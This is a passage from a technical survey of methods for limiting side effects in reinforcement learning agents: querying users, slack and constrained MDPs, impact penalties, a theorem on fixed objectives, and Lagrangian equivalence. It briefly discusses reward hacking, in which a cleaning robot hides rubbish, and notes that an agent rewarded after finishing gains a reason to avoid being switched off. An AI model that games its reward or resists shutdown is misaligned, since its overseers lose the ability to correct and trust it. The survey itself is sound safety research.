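The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Suppose that this route takes 10 steps. A route through a closed door takes 14 steps if the robot may also move a box, and 17 if it has to walk around the boxes. A route that changes nothing takes 25. If the robot can ask about two features, its options are:

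| Question | Worst case | Robot's route | Route after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User allows only door and box | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | User allows only door and box | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Door and box | User allows only carpet | 25 | 10 | 15 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Permission to move the box is useless without permission to open the door.

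Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six-by-six grids with ten randomly placed carpets and at least one carpet-free route. Over 1,500 trials, their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four of them. No people took part, so the tests did not measure whether users can answer the questions reliably.

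With this method, a badly chosen question may leave the agent with a slower route, but it can't make the agent less safe, because the agent never changes a feature without permission. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers agents that start without a safe policy. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

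### Allowing a set loss of task value

If no safe policy exists, Zhang and colleagues' agent stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this too strict for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. If a robot needs ten times as long to push a box around a rug as across it, the owner may prefer a dirty rug. Their method, which they first published in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), ranks the task above side effects but lets the agent give up a fixed amount of task value, the slack, to reduce them. It has three steps:

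1. The agent collects feedback about the side effects of its actions, from a person or by exploring a simulator.
2. A statistical model uses this feedback to predict a penalty for each action in each state, including those that nobody has judged.
3. The agent plans again, minimising the predicted penalty while keeping the loss of task value within the slack.

An algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and taking the difference in value. For the box-carrying robot, the difference between the direct route and the detour is about 0.08. If the task is impossible without side effects, the user has to choose the slack.

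Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method with simulated feedback in two gridworlds. In one, an agent pushed a box across a floor with rugs, and in the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The type of feedback made a large difference:

| Feedback | What the person does | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives a number for randomly chosen actions | Far fewer side effects after 500 answers | People can rarely give exact numbers |
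| Strict approval | Accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | Far fewer side effects after 500 answers | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Corrections | Watches the agent and replaces bad actions | Needed little data | Needs constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task from start to finish | Did not always reduce side effects, even with more data | No information about states the person never visits |

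Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried a version of relative reachability adapted to use the learned penalties. It performed poorly, although with a perfect model of the side effects it sometimes did about as well as the best possible agent. These results are weak evidence about relative reachability itself, which was designed to work without such a model. The researchers acknowledge that a direct comparison wasn't feasible.

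The vase example shows a more serious flaw in the slack method. In each state, the agent may choose only actions whose task value is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best action's, so it can't use the whole slack $\delta$ in one step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of 0.08, this allowance is 0.004. The first step of the detour lowers the expected value by 0.08, which equals the full slack but exceeds the allowance, so the method rules out the detour and the robot breaks the vase.

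In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in experiments. Their robot could protect a rug by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5, which equalled its slack. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the slack allowed a loss of only 0.05 per state, so the robot never wrapped the box, even with perfect knowledge of the side effects. In larger tests, the slack method did no better than ignoring side effects. The good results in 2022 came with a discount factor of 0.95, which allows five times as much loss per state and may explain part of the difference.

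Later work has tried to get more from each answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose where to ask and what form the answer should take. The robot groups similar states and asks more often in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses the form of feedback based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort the answer takes and how likely the person is to reply. In their example, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is a severe one, so a rating is more useful than a plain "no". They replace the slack with fixed weights on the task and the penalty. This avoids the problem with the allowance per state, but once again someone has to choose the weights.

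### Judging whole runs

A passenger may not mind if a car splashes through one puddle but may object if it splashes through puddles all the way home. A penalty on individual actions can't express this unless the state includes a count of puddles. These side effects are non-Markovian because their severity depends on the agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in a run.

Srivastava and colleagues learn to predict such effects as follows:

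1. Someone labels past runs as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful.
2. An algorithm fits a finite state controller to the labels. This is a small machine with a handful of internal nodes, which moves from node to node as events occur and predicts a label at the end of the run.
3. The agent adds the controller's current node to its own state, so that it can plan with the history in view.
4. It solves a constrained MDP with one limit on the loss of task value and another on the expected frequency of each kind of harm.

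The limit on task value applies to the total, so the agent can use all its slack on one action, which would let the vase robot take the detour. In a box-pushing test, harm was mild if the robot dirtied up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. An eight-node controller trained on 75 labelled runs classified about 91% of new runs correctly. With a slack of 20% of task value, the agent caused no side effects in 10,000 simulated runs, whereas an agent that ignored side effects caused severe harm in 95%. With a slack of 15%, the planner found no solution.

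The small number of labels is impressive, but the designer also has to translate raw states into relevant events, such as "high speed" or "puddle with pedestrians nearby". The controller can only learn about harm that shows up in these events, so the designer still has to list some of the hazards in advance.

Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, do without this translation. They train a recurrent neural network, which processes a run step by step and keeps a running summary, to estimate the probability $\hat{C}_i(\tau)$ that run $\tau$ contains harm of type $i$. The agent then maximises reward subject to

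$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \hat{C}_i(\tau) \right] \le d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the tolerable share of such runs. They solve this with the Lagrangian method, but a label for a whole run doesn't reveal which action was to blame. A simple algorithm makes every action in a harmful run less likely, including the innocent ones. Low and colleagues instead use a model of the environment to calculate how a small change in each action would alter the network's prediction, and mostly adjust the actions that matter.

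One test of the new method involved heating a building where, unknown to the designer, one room contained servers. The reward was highest at about 21.75 degrees, but the servers needed to stay below 21. A run counted as harmless if the server room was never too warm for more than one step in a row, and at least 95% of runs had to be harmless. An agent trained only on the reward violated this requirement throughout, while most training runs with the new method produced a safe policy.

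In box-pushing, where harm depended on single actions, the new method reduced the average penalty to 0.30, compared with 59 for the simple algorithm. The 2022 slack method also did well there, with 0.76, so it doesn't always perform as badly as it did in Srivastava and colleagues' tests.

The heating classifier needed close to 200,000 labelled runs. At ten seconds per label, that would take a person more than 550 hours, so the method probably needs an automatic source of labels. Newer methods try to learn more from sparse labels. *TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on whole runs to estimate how much each step contributed to a violation. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses only a record of whether a safety monitor stopped each run, and divides responsibility for each stop among the earlier steps. A standard constrained algorithm can then learn from these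 step-level labels, but the monitor must already be able to detect the harm. Information about later damage can also help language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), identifying the code that had broken later tests cut harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%.

### Comparing the agent with a safe driver

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, start with outcomes that a designer has already marked as bad, and try to work out which of them the agent caused. If a truck is already skidding towards a wall, no policy may be able to prevent a collision. A Lagrangian method would nevertheless keep raising its multiplier, which can destabilise learning. Vaskov and colleagues therefore penalise only the harm that a default safe policy, such as braking hard, would have avoided:

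1. The agent drives in a simulator, which records random events such as changes in road friction.
2. From each state that the agent visits, the simulator calculates what would have happened if the vehicle had braked under the same random events.
3. The harm is the amount by which the agent's worst violation exceeds the worst violation under braking, or zero if it doesn't.
4. The Lagrangian method raises the penalty as long as the average of the largest harm in each run is above zero.

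Without discounting, the harm from state $s$ is

$$H(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \max\left(0, \; G_{\pi}(s) - \max(0, G_{\mu}(s)) \right) \right]$$

where $G_{\pi}(s)$ is the worst later violation under the agent's policy and $G_{\mu}(s)$ is the worst under the default. If the agent's violation is 5 and braking would have led to 2, the harm is 3. If braking would have avoided the collision, it is 5.

Comparing the two policies under the same random events can reveal harm that comparing their averages would miss. Suppose that braking leads to a violation of 1 only on an icy road, the agent's policy leads to a violation of 1 only on a dry road, and the two conditions are equally likely. Both policies average 0.5, so comparing the averages shows no harm. Comparing them on each road shows that the agent caused a harm of 1 on the dry road and none on the icy road, for an average harm of 0.5.

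Vaskov and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover in a U-shaped corridor and on a tractor-trailer that had to park. They started many runs in states from which the default policy couldn't prevent a violation. For the rover, limiting the probability of harm worked best, with harm in 2% of runs compared with 6% for the better of two existing methods. For the tractor-trailer, limiting the severity of harm worked best, with harm in 11% of runs compared with 18%, though 11% is still high for a truck.

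The comparison with braking closely resembles the inaction baseline. Doing nothing would crash a car on a winding road, so braking is a better default, but only because someone who understands driving chose it.

Vaskov and colleagues restart the comparison from every state, as a stepwise baseline does, but they follow the agent's own policy into the future and take the largest harm found at any point. This should avoid the open-door problem, in which the wind breaks a vase after the agent has left. If broken vases violate a constraint and the default is to stay inside, leaving the door open counts as harm, but closing it in time doesn't. Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. The formula can treat these cases correctly because the designer has already specified that broken vases are bad, which is information an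 inaction baseline doesn't have.

*Do No Harm* cites none of the papers on impact measures. Vaskov and colleagues took their definition of harm from a 2022 paper by Richens, Beard and Thompson, and believed they were the first to apply counterfactual reasoning to constrained reinforcement learning.

### Effects that nobody has shown the agent

The methods give different results when an effect is missing from the agent's instructions and data:

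| Method | What people supply | An effect nobody has mentioned or shown |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A list of features and answers to questions | The agent avoids it if it changes a listed feature |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues | Feedback on actions and sometimes the slack | The agent avoids it only if the model predicts harm from similar cases |
| Srivastava and colleagues; Low and colleagues | Labelled runs and tolerances | The agent avoids it only if the run resembles a harmful one |
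| Vaskov and colleagues | Constraints, a safe default policy and a simulator | The agent ignores it |

Zhang and colleagues' agent does not move or break an unfamiliar vase until it has permission. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot initially assumes that none of its actions has side effects, and revises this when someone objects. The cautious assumption seems better suited to irreversible harm, while the permissive one lets a robot start work without asking questions but may let it cause damage before anyone objects.

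Caution doesn't help if the agent's features don't include the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues showed this by removing the floor type from their box-pushing agent's state. The agent could no longer distinguish rug from bare floor, so it received conflicting feedback about what looked like the same action and learned poorly.

In such cases, they suggest changing the environment instead. The agent shows a person some sample runs, and the person makes a small change, such as removing the rug, if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks. The agent then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it makes the task impossible. This can prevent harm that the agent cannot represent, as long as the person notices it in the sample runs.

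In the encyclopaedia entry *Negative side effects*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues argue that once a side effect becomes a constraint or a secondary objective, it is part of the specification. They see the real difficulty as harm about which the agent gets no feedback in training or in use. This is a fair criticism of methods that need examples of harm, but it applies less to Zhang and colleagues' method, which protects listed features that nobody has discussed.

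Several recent methods need less explicit information about what is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where the agent must learn both the cost function and its limit. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses safe demonstrations of a task with a known reward. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) includes a learned collision-avoidance constraint for a quadcopter.

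Safe demonstrations are easier to collect than examples of harm, but they are ambiguous. If a person takes a longer route around a vase, the agent can infer that the shorter route is undesirable in some way. If the vase was never in the way, the demonstration contains no evidence about whether the agent may break it.

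## Who supplies the safety specification

All the methods above need some information about what people value, and the two literatures differ mainly on who should supply it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides a designer's ideal reward into a task part, which describes the job, and an environment part, which describes how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the job is. Designers usually know the job well, but they are more likely to get the environment part wrong because it has to cover everything else that could happen.

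In safe reinforcement learning, the designer writes the part of the safety specification that concerns the environment as a set of costs. Researchers who study impact penalties instead assume, as a rough approximation, that large changes to the world are usually bad.

### The charge against constraints

Turner and colleagues state the charge briefly: if the objective is misspecified, safe reinforcement learning agents "can converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies". The word "arbitrarily" is justified. A constraint limits only the cost that the designer wrote down. Suppose that the written cost $C$ differs from the true cost $C^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ at any step. Then for every policy

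$$\left| J_{C^*}(\pi) - J_C(\pi) \right| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, a policy that exactly meets its written limit can exceed the intended limit by 1. If the designer forgot a hazard, $\epsilon$ is as large as the harm, and the bound offers no protection.

The error can also be in the reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for visible cleanliness might hide the rubbish, and a limit on collisions wouldn't stop it.

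Ray and colleagues, who favour constraints, accept that a mistake in the cost function can make an agent unsafe, just as a mistake in the reward function can. This is why critics say that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function.

### The reply: learn the costs and reuse them

Ray and colleagues say that agents can learn costs from human data, rather than relying on people to write good ones by hand, and that a cost such as the one for striking a human should transfer between tasks. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and helps agents meet them more reliably. An algorithm with the right structure built in has fewer possibilities to search, so it should need less data.

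They did not test this in 2019, but there is now some evidence for the part about transfer. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an algorithm inferred constraints from one simulated four-legged robot and applied them to two others, a simple point robot with a different reward and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both did as well as an expert. With constraints from two other methods, the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored constraints.

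*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) compares learning constraints with imitation, in which an agent copies the demonstrated behaviour. In gridworlds, imitation did equally well on the original task and on new goals, but became unsafe when the effects of actions changed. In a simulated road intersection, imitation was much worse on new tasks and again unsafe in a changed environment, while the learned constraints kept violations low throughout. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a robot that learned to carry a tray safely and could still do so when an unforeseen T-shaped object was present.

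These results make the reply fairly convincing for hazards that people have already shown the agent. They also narrow the disagreement, since Amodei and colleagues had likewise hoped that agents could reuse what they learned about side effects. But in each test the demonstrations contained evidence of the constraint, and the charge is mainly about hazards without such evidence.

Human data can also omit a safety requirement in a way that is hard to detect. Singha's method gives less weight to a reward when human ratings of it vary or when the agent's value estimates disagree. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests with simulated raters. But it relies on the assumption that errors in the reward are larger where uncertainty is higher. If none of the raters considers that the direct route would break a vase, they may all rate that route highly, and their ratings would not reveal the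 error.

### The vase with and without a label

Safety Gym contains both versions of the vase problem. The easier goal-reaching environments have a vase with no cost attached, while in the harder ones the robot incurs a cost whenever it touches or moves a vase. The vases are small movable blocks that represent fragile objects. The easier box-pushing environments also have a pillar with no cost. Anyone who builds a new environment can choose how many objects of each kind to include and whether contact with each kind counts as unsafe.

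A setting therefore determines whether the same block is a hazard or part of the scenery. The benchmark measures how well algorithms satisfy stated costs, so this isn't a flaw. But a good score is not evidence for or against the charge, because the designer has already decided what matters.

An impact penalty has to protect the vase without a label marking it as fragile. It can do this in the box-carrying room, because breaking the vase puts half the states out of reach. It might do little for an unlabelled vase in Safety Gym, where the vase is a movable block that the robot can often push back after nudging it. Safety Gym represents the damage only as a cost, and an impact penalty can detect fragility only if the object actually breaks in the simulation.

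Relative reachability also can't distinguish a vase from rubbish. Suppose the owner has left an old jam jar on the floor, doesn't mind if the robot breaks it, and would prefer a quick delivery. Breaking the jar is as irreversible as breaking the vase, so relative reachability penalizes both equally, and no penalty weight makes the robot spare the vase but drive through the jar. A designer who knows about both objects can give the vase a cost of 1 and the jar a cost of 0.

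Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, and that explicit lists can be enough for agents in a narrow range of environments. That seems to cover a warehouse with a fixed layout but not a stranger's house, where an impact penalty is also most likely to protect things that nobody wants protected.

### The judgements inside an impact penalty

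The charge can also be made against impact penalties. Lindner and colleagues examine each choice in the design of these penalties and find that most depend on what the designer values.

The baseline is one example. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that each baseline involves an assumption about how the world came to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suited them when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will make it suit them, and stepwise inaction assumes that those processes will continue to do so as they respond to the agent's actions. None of these assumptions is safe everywhere. The winding-road example showed that stepwise inaction can be disastrous in a car, and Lindner and colleagues add that the original inaction baseline is no better if the agent takes over a moving car. An expert can write a safer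 default, but Lindner and colleagues describe designing one for continuous control as an open problem.

The deviation measure has to rank changes by how bad they are. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction earns 10 points and releases 2 kilograms of poison, while another earns 10 points and releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per kilogram, the totals are $10 - 2\lambda$ and $10 - 5\lambda$. The controller chooses the poison for any weight between 0 and 5 and shuts the plant down for any weight above 5, so no weight makes it prefer the oxygen. The same penalty would also discourage welcome surprises, such as a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

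Relative reachability and AUP don't measure mass. Either might detect the poison if it killed the fish in a river and so ruled out many future states or goals. Lindner and colleagues agree that AUP can distinguish good changes from bad ones if its auxiliary rewards reflect what the designer cares about. But then someone has to write those rewards, and can get them wrong as with any other reward. The best answer to this problem is Turner and colleagues' finding that five random rewards were enough to protect a crate in a gridworld, because nobody had chosen those rewards for their meaning.

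Even random rewards depend on the state representation, the list of features that the agent uses to describe the world. Suppose one of the two vases in the earlier example is replaced with a patch of dust that the robot can disturb but can't restore. Disturbing the dust halves the number of reachable states, as breaking the vase does, so both penalties are 0.5. If the designer leaves either object out of the representation, the penalty for disturbing or breaking it is zero. The designer in effect supplies a list of features instead of a list of hazards. This is an improvement, because the designer can include an object without deciding whether it matters, but the penalty still depends on the designer's choices.

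Armstrong and Levinstein recommended using coarse, meaningful features so that an agent doesn't react to trivial differences. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Where small disturbances grow, as they do in weather, almost any action eventually changes even the coarse features. An advanced agent might also benefit from revising its own representation, and its designer would then no longer control how fine the features are.

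The penalty weight sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid a given change. Turner and colleagues describe it as how strongly the designer suspects that the reward is wrong. They advise starting with a high weight and lowering it, but Lindner and colleagues object that the range of good weights may be narrow. Suppose only weights between 0.2 and 0.4 produce useful and safe behaviour. A designer who starts at 2 and lowers the weight in steps of 0.5 will go from an agent that does nothing at 0.5 to one with no penalty at 0.

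Krakovna and colleagues proposed to remedy offsetting by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, but this has a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues note that a reward large enough to stop an agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished task. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

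Impact penalties still depend on the designer's judgement, but they seem to need less of it than cost functions do, because one baseline and one deviation measure can cover vases, files and factory machines. A cost function usually covers only the hazards its designer had in mind. However, the judgements behind an impact penalty are harder to inspect. Anyone can check whether a list of hazards includes broken vases, but few people could predict from a baseline and a deviation measure which reaction a chemical plant will use.

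Lindner and colleagues still consider impact penalties promising, and one of their suggestions combines the two approaches. The agent could ask a person about a large impact instead of subtracting it from the reward. The impact measure would then be used only to choose the questions, which the owner of the jar and the vase could answer.

### A theorem about objectives fixed in advance

The argument that no list can be complete is usually informal, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical version. It considers objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The designer's true reward $r^*$ assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1, but the agent maximises a proxy $\hat{r}$, which the designer may have written by hand or derived from human feedback.

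The theorem gives a minimum for $\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r})$, the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. It compares two kinds of ignorance:

- A policy chosen without any information usually does little harm. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies on the floor. The best expected result of such a policy is $V_0$.
- A highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world completely. The best expected result of this is $\bar{V}$, with standard deviation $\bar{\sigma}$, and Marklund and colleagues expect both to be close to zero.

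A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ and $V_0$. If the agent stays at or above the threshold, then

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; D_{KL}\!\left( \mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2) \right)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$, averaged over the environments it might be in. $D_{KL}$ measures how much two biased coins differ, where one lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$. $D_{KL}$ grows as safe outcomes become harder to find by chance.

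The fraction in front is large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome isn't enough if the agent probably can't reach it. The proxy has to rank safe outcomes highly across many possible environments, so that the best-scoring option is acceptable whichever outcomes the agent can reach.

The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy.
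- The designer fixes the proxy in advance. Given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.
- The true reward is independent of which outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, the agent can bring about.

The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2 = 0.01$, the coin term is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is less than many training datasets. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

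The assumption of independent rewards is the hardest to accept, because it means that an agent that learns one broken vase is bad learns nothing about the next. Ray and colleagues' conjecture about transfer assumes the opposite. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. The fraction then depends on the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a billion. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one outcome is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the factor falls from a billion to a thousand. If the outcomes are always attainable together, the factor stays at a billion. Marklund and colleagues consider the second case more natural, so they expect generalisation to help little, but this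 too is a judgement about real environments.

They have since revised their definition of catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they call an early version of it problematic, because it relied on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would actually do. The new definition uses the value $V^{\varnothing}$ of a world without the agent and the value $V^{\perp}$ of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. A result $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

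$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\varnothing}$$

In their gridworld example, these values are about 7.8 without the agent and 0 for the unrelated course of events. An accident that lowered the value from 7.8 to 7.7 would be catastrophic only to degree 0.013, while one that lowered it to 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. A broken vase belongs at the low end of this scale, so an incomplete list of household hazards may be a nuisance but not the kind of failure the theorem is about.

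### Whether the theorem covers constraints and impact penalties

A designer can usually write a ban on certain outcomes as a very low reward for them. The ban then becomes part of the proxy, and its information counts towards the total the designer has to supply. The same is true of a ban learned from people, if nobody updates it after training. So, as far as its assumptions hold, the theorem weighs against Ray and colleagues' reply as well as handwritten lists.

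The theorem doesn't strictly cover a limit on an expected total cost, because the agent no longer maximises a single fixed function. But the same argument about information probably applies if the costs depend only on outcomes and the designer sets them in advance. The theorem doesn't cover rules about actions, such as a shield that blocks certain valve positions, because they restrict what the agent can do whatever its goal.

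Impact penalties mostly fall outside it too, because they break the assumption that the proxy is independent of the environment. The baseline is what would happen in the agent's environment if the agent did nothing, and reachability depends on how that environment works. In an extreme case, an agent in a deterministic world earns 1 if the outcome is exactly what would have happened had it done nothing, and 0 otherwise. The designer has supplied almost no information about human preferences, yet the result is as harmless as doing nothing. The information comes from the environment, which people have already arranged to suit themselves.

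This agent is safe but useless, and the theorem does not show whether an impact penalty stays safe when the agent also has a task. A crude deviation measure could still fail badly. For example, a capable controller that minimises the mass of its waste might release a few grams of something lethal.

A third theorem supports some form of restraint. It shows that, however few bits the designer supplies, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than $V_0$, provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The agent is penalised for moving away from those policies. This resembles an impact penalty, but it measures distance between policies instead of between states of the world. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right level of optimisation, and the same difficulty arises in choosing the penalty weight.

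The other remedy Marklund and colleagues suggest is to keep updating the objective through feedback and questions. Their results assume a fixed proxy, so they don't apply to an agent like Zhang and colleagues', which asks before it changes an unfamiliar feature.

### An experiment that would separate the sides

SafeLife has a hidden score for damage, and Safety Gym has labelled costs, but a fair test needs both. It could use simulated houses containing some objects that break permanently, only some of which matter to the owner, and others that are easy to put back. Designers and raters would see a few houses, then prepare an agent for other houses with new tasks and at least one kind of valuable object they had never seen.

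One group would write costs by hand, another would learn them from people's judgements, a third would use an impact penalty, and a fourth would combine a penalty with learned costs. Each group would get the same number of hours of human work, including time spent choosing features, baselines and weights, and nobody could tune a method on the hidden score. The researchers would compare the agents at equal task performance, and count detours around worthless objects as well as damage to valuable ones. They would train each agent until its performance stopped improving, to separate bad specifications from bad learning.

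If Ray and colleagues are right, the learned costs should carry over to the new tasks, and adding an impact penalty should make little difference. If Turner and colleagues are right, the penalty should prevent much of the damage to the unfamiliar objects, while the learned costs should protect only those that resemble known ones. If Lindner and colleagues' criticism is right, the penalty's results should change a great deal when a different team chooses the baseline and the features. Repeating the test with more capable agents and the same specifications would show whether hidden damage grows with capability, as Marklund and colleagues expect for fixed objectives.

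## Whether penalties and constraints are the same mathematics

Even if both sides agreed on what counts as harm, they could still disagree about how an agent should account for it. Alignment researchers mostly subtract harm from the reward at some weight, while safe reinforcement learning researchers limit its expected total. The Lagrangian method turns a limit into a weight during training, and in a single, known environment the two approaches are nearly equivalent. But a limit can express some requirements that no fixed weight can, and an impact penalty adapts to its environment in a way that an ordinary cost function doesn't.

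### Constrained problems as linear programmes

The connection is easiest to see if one describes a policy by how often the agent does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$x_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s, \, a_t = a)$$

This is the discounted share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares add up to 1. To get the expected total reward, one multiplies each reward by its share and adds up the results:

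$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a) \, r(s,a)$$

The expected total cost has the same form, with $c$ in place of $r$.

Not every set of shares is possible, because the agent can only be in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the shares have to satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a') \, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s$$

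Any non-negative shares that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total share of state $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that state. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) includes a standard lemma that even a policy based on the agent's whole history has the same occupancy measure as some policy based only on the current state. Memory therefore doesn't help an agent in this kind of problem.

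The constrained MDP now becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d$$

together with the equations above. Everything in it is linear in $x$, so it is a linear programme, and standard software can solve it if there aren't too many states.

### Why a matching weight exists

Let $v(b)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve with an expected cost of at most $b$. Raising the budget $b$ never reduces $v(b)$. The function is also concave, because the agent can mix policies. If it tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best policy for a budget of 0 and the best for a budget of 0.2, its expected cost is at most 0.1 and its expected reward is the average of the two. So $v(0.1)$ is at least halfway between $v(0)$ and $v(0.2)$.

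For a curve of this shape, one can draw a straight line that touches it at the budget $d$ and never passes below it. Let $\lambda^*$ be the slope of this line. Then for every policy

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; v(J_C(\pi)) \;\le\; v(d) + \lambda^* \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right)$$

and moving the last term to the left gives

$$J(\pi) - \lambda^* \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right) \;\le\; v(d)$$

The left side is the Lagrangian, which is the penalised reward plus a constant, $\lambda^* d$. No policy can make it exceed $v(d)$, and the best constrained policy reaches $v(d)$ because either it uses its whole budget or $\lambda^*$ is zero. At the weight $\lambda^*$, the penalised problem therefore has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, once the constant is included. The multiplier is also the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of extra budget.

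With finitely many states and actions, such a weight exists whenever some policy meets the limit. This isn't guaranteed for neural-network policies. In their analysis of CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy's cost is strictly below the limit, which is impossible if the limit is zero and costs are never negative. They also prove a weaker result than the linear programme gives, namely that their method and the original problem have the same solutions to the first-order conditions for an optimum. Such a solution need not be the best policy overall.

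### Two routes and a budget

A penalty and a constraint can give the same optimal value but lead to different behaviour. Suppose a robot can take a short route that earns 10 but breaks a vase 20% of the time, or a long route that earns 7 and breaks nothing. The expected costs are 0.2 and 0, and the designer sets a budget of 0.1.

If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $7 + 3p$ and its expected cost is $0.2p$. The budget limits $p$ to 0.5, so the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 8.5 on average.

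With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the short route is worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the long route is still worth 7:

| Weight | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice | Value of that choice plus $0.1\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 7 | Short | 9.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | Short | 9 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | Either | 8.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | Long | 9 |
| 30 | 4 | 7 | Long | 10 |

The last column shows the best value of the Lagrangian at each weight. It is lowest at 15, where it equals the constrained optimum of 8.5, as predicted above. But at a weight of 15 the robot is indifferent between the routes, and therefore between all mixtures of them. It might always take the short route, at twice the permitted cost, or always take the long one and earn 1.5 less than the constrained optimum. Below 15 it always takes the short route and above 15 always the long one, so no weight guarantees the optimal mixture.

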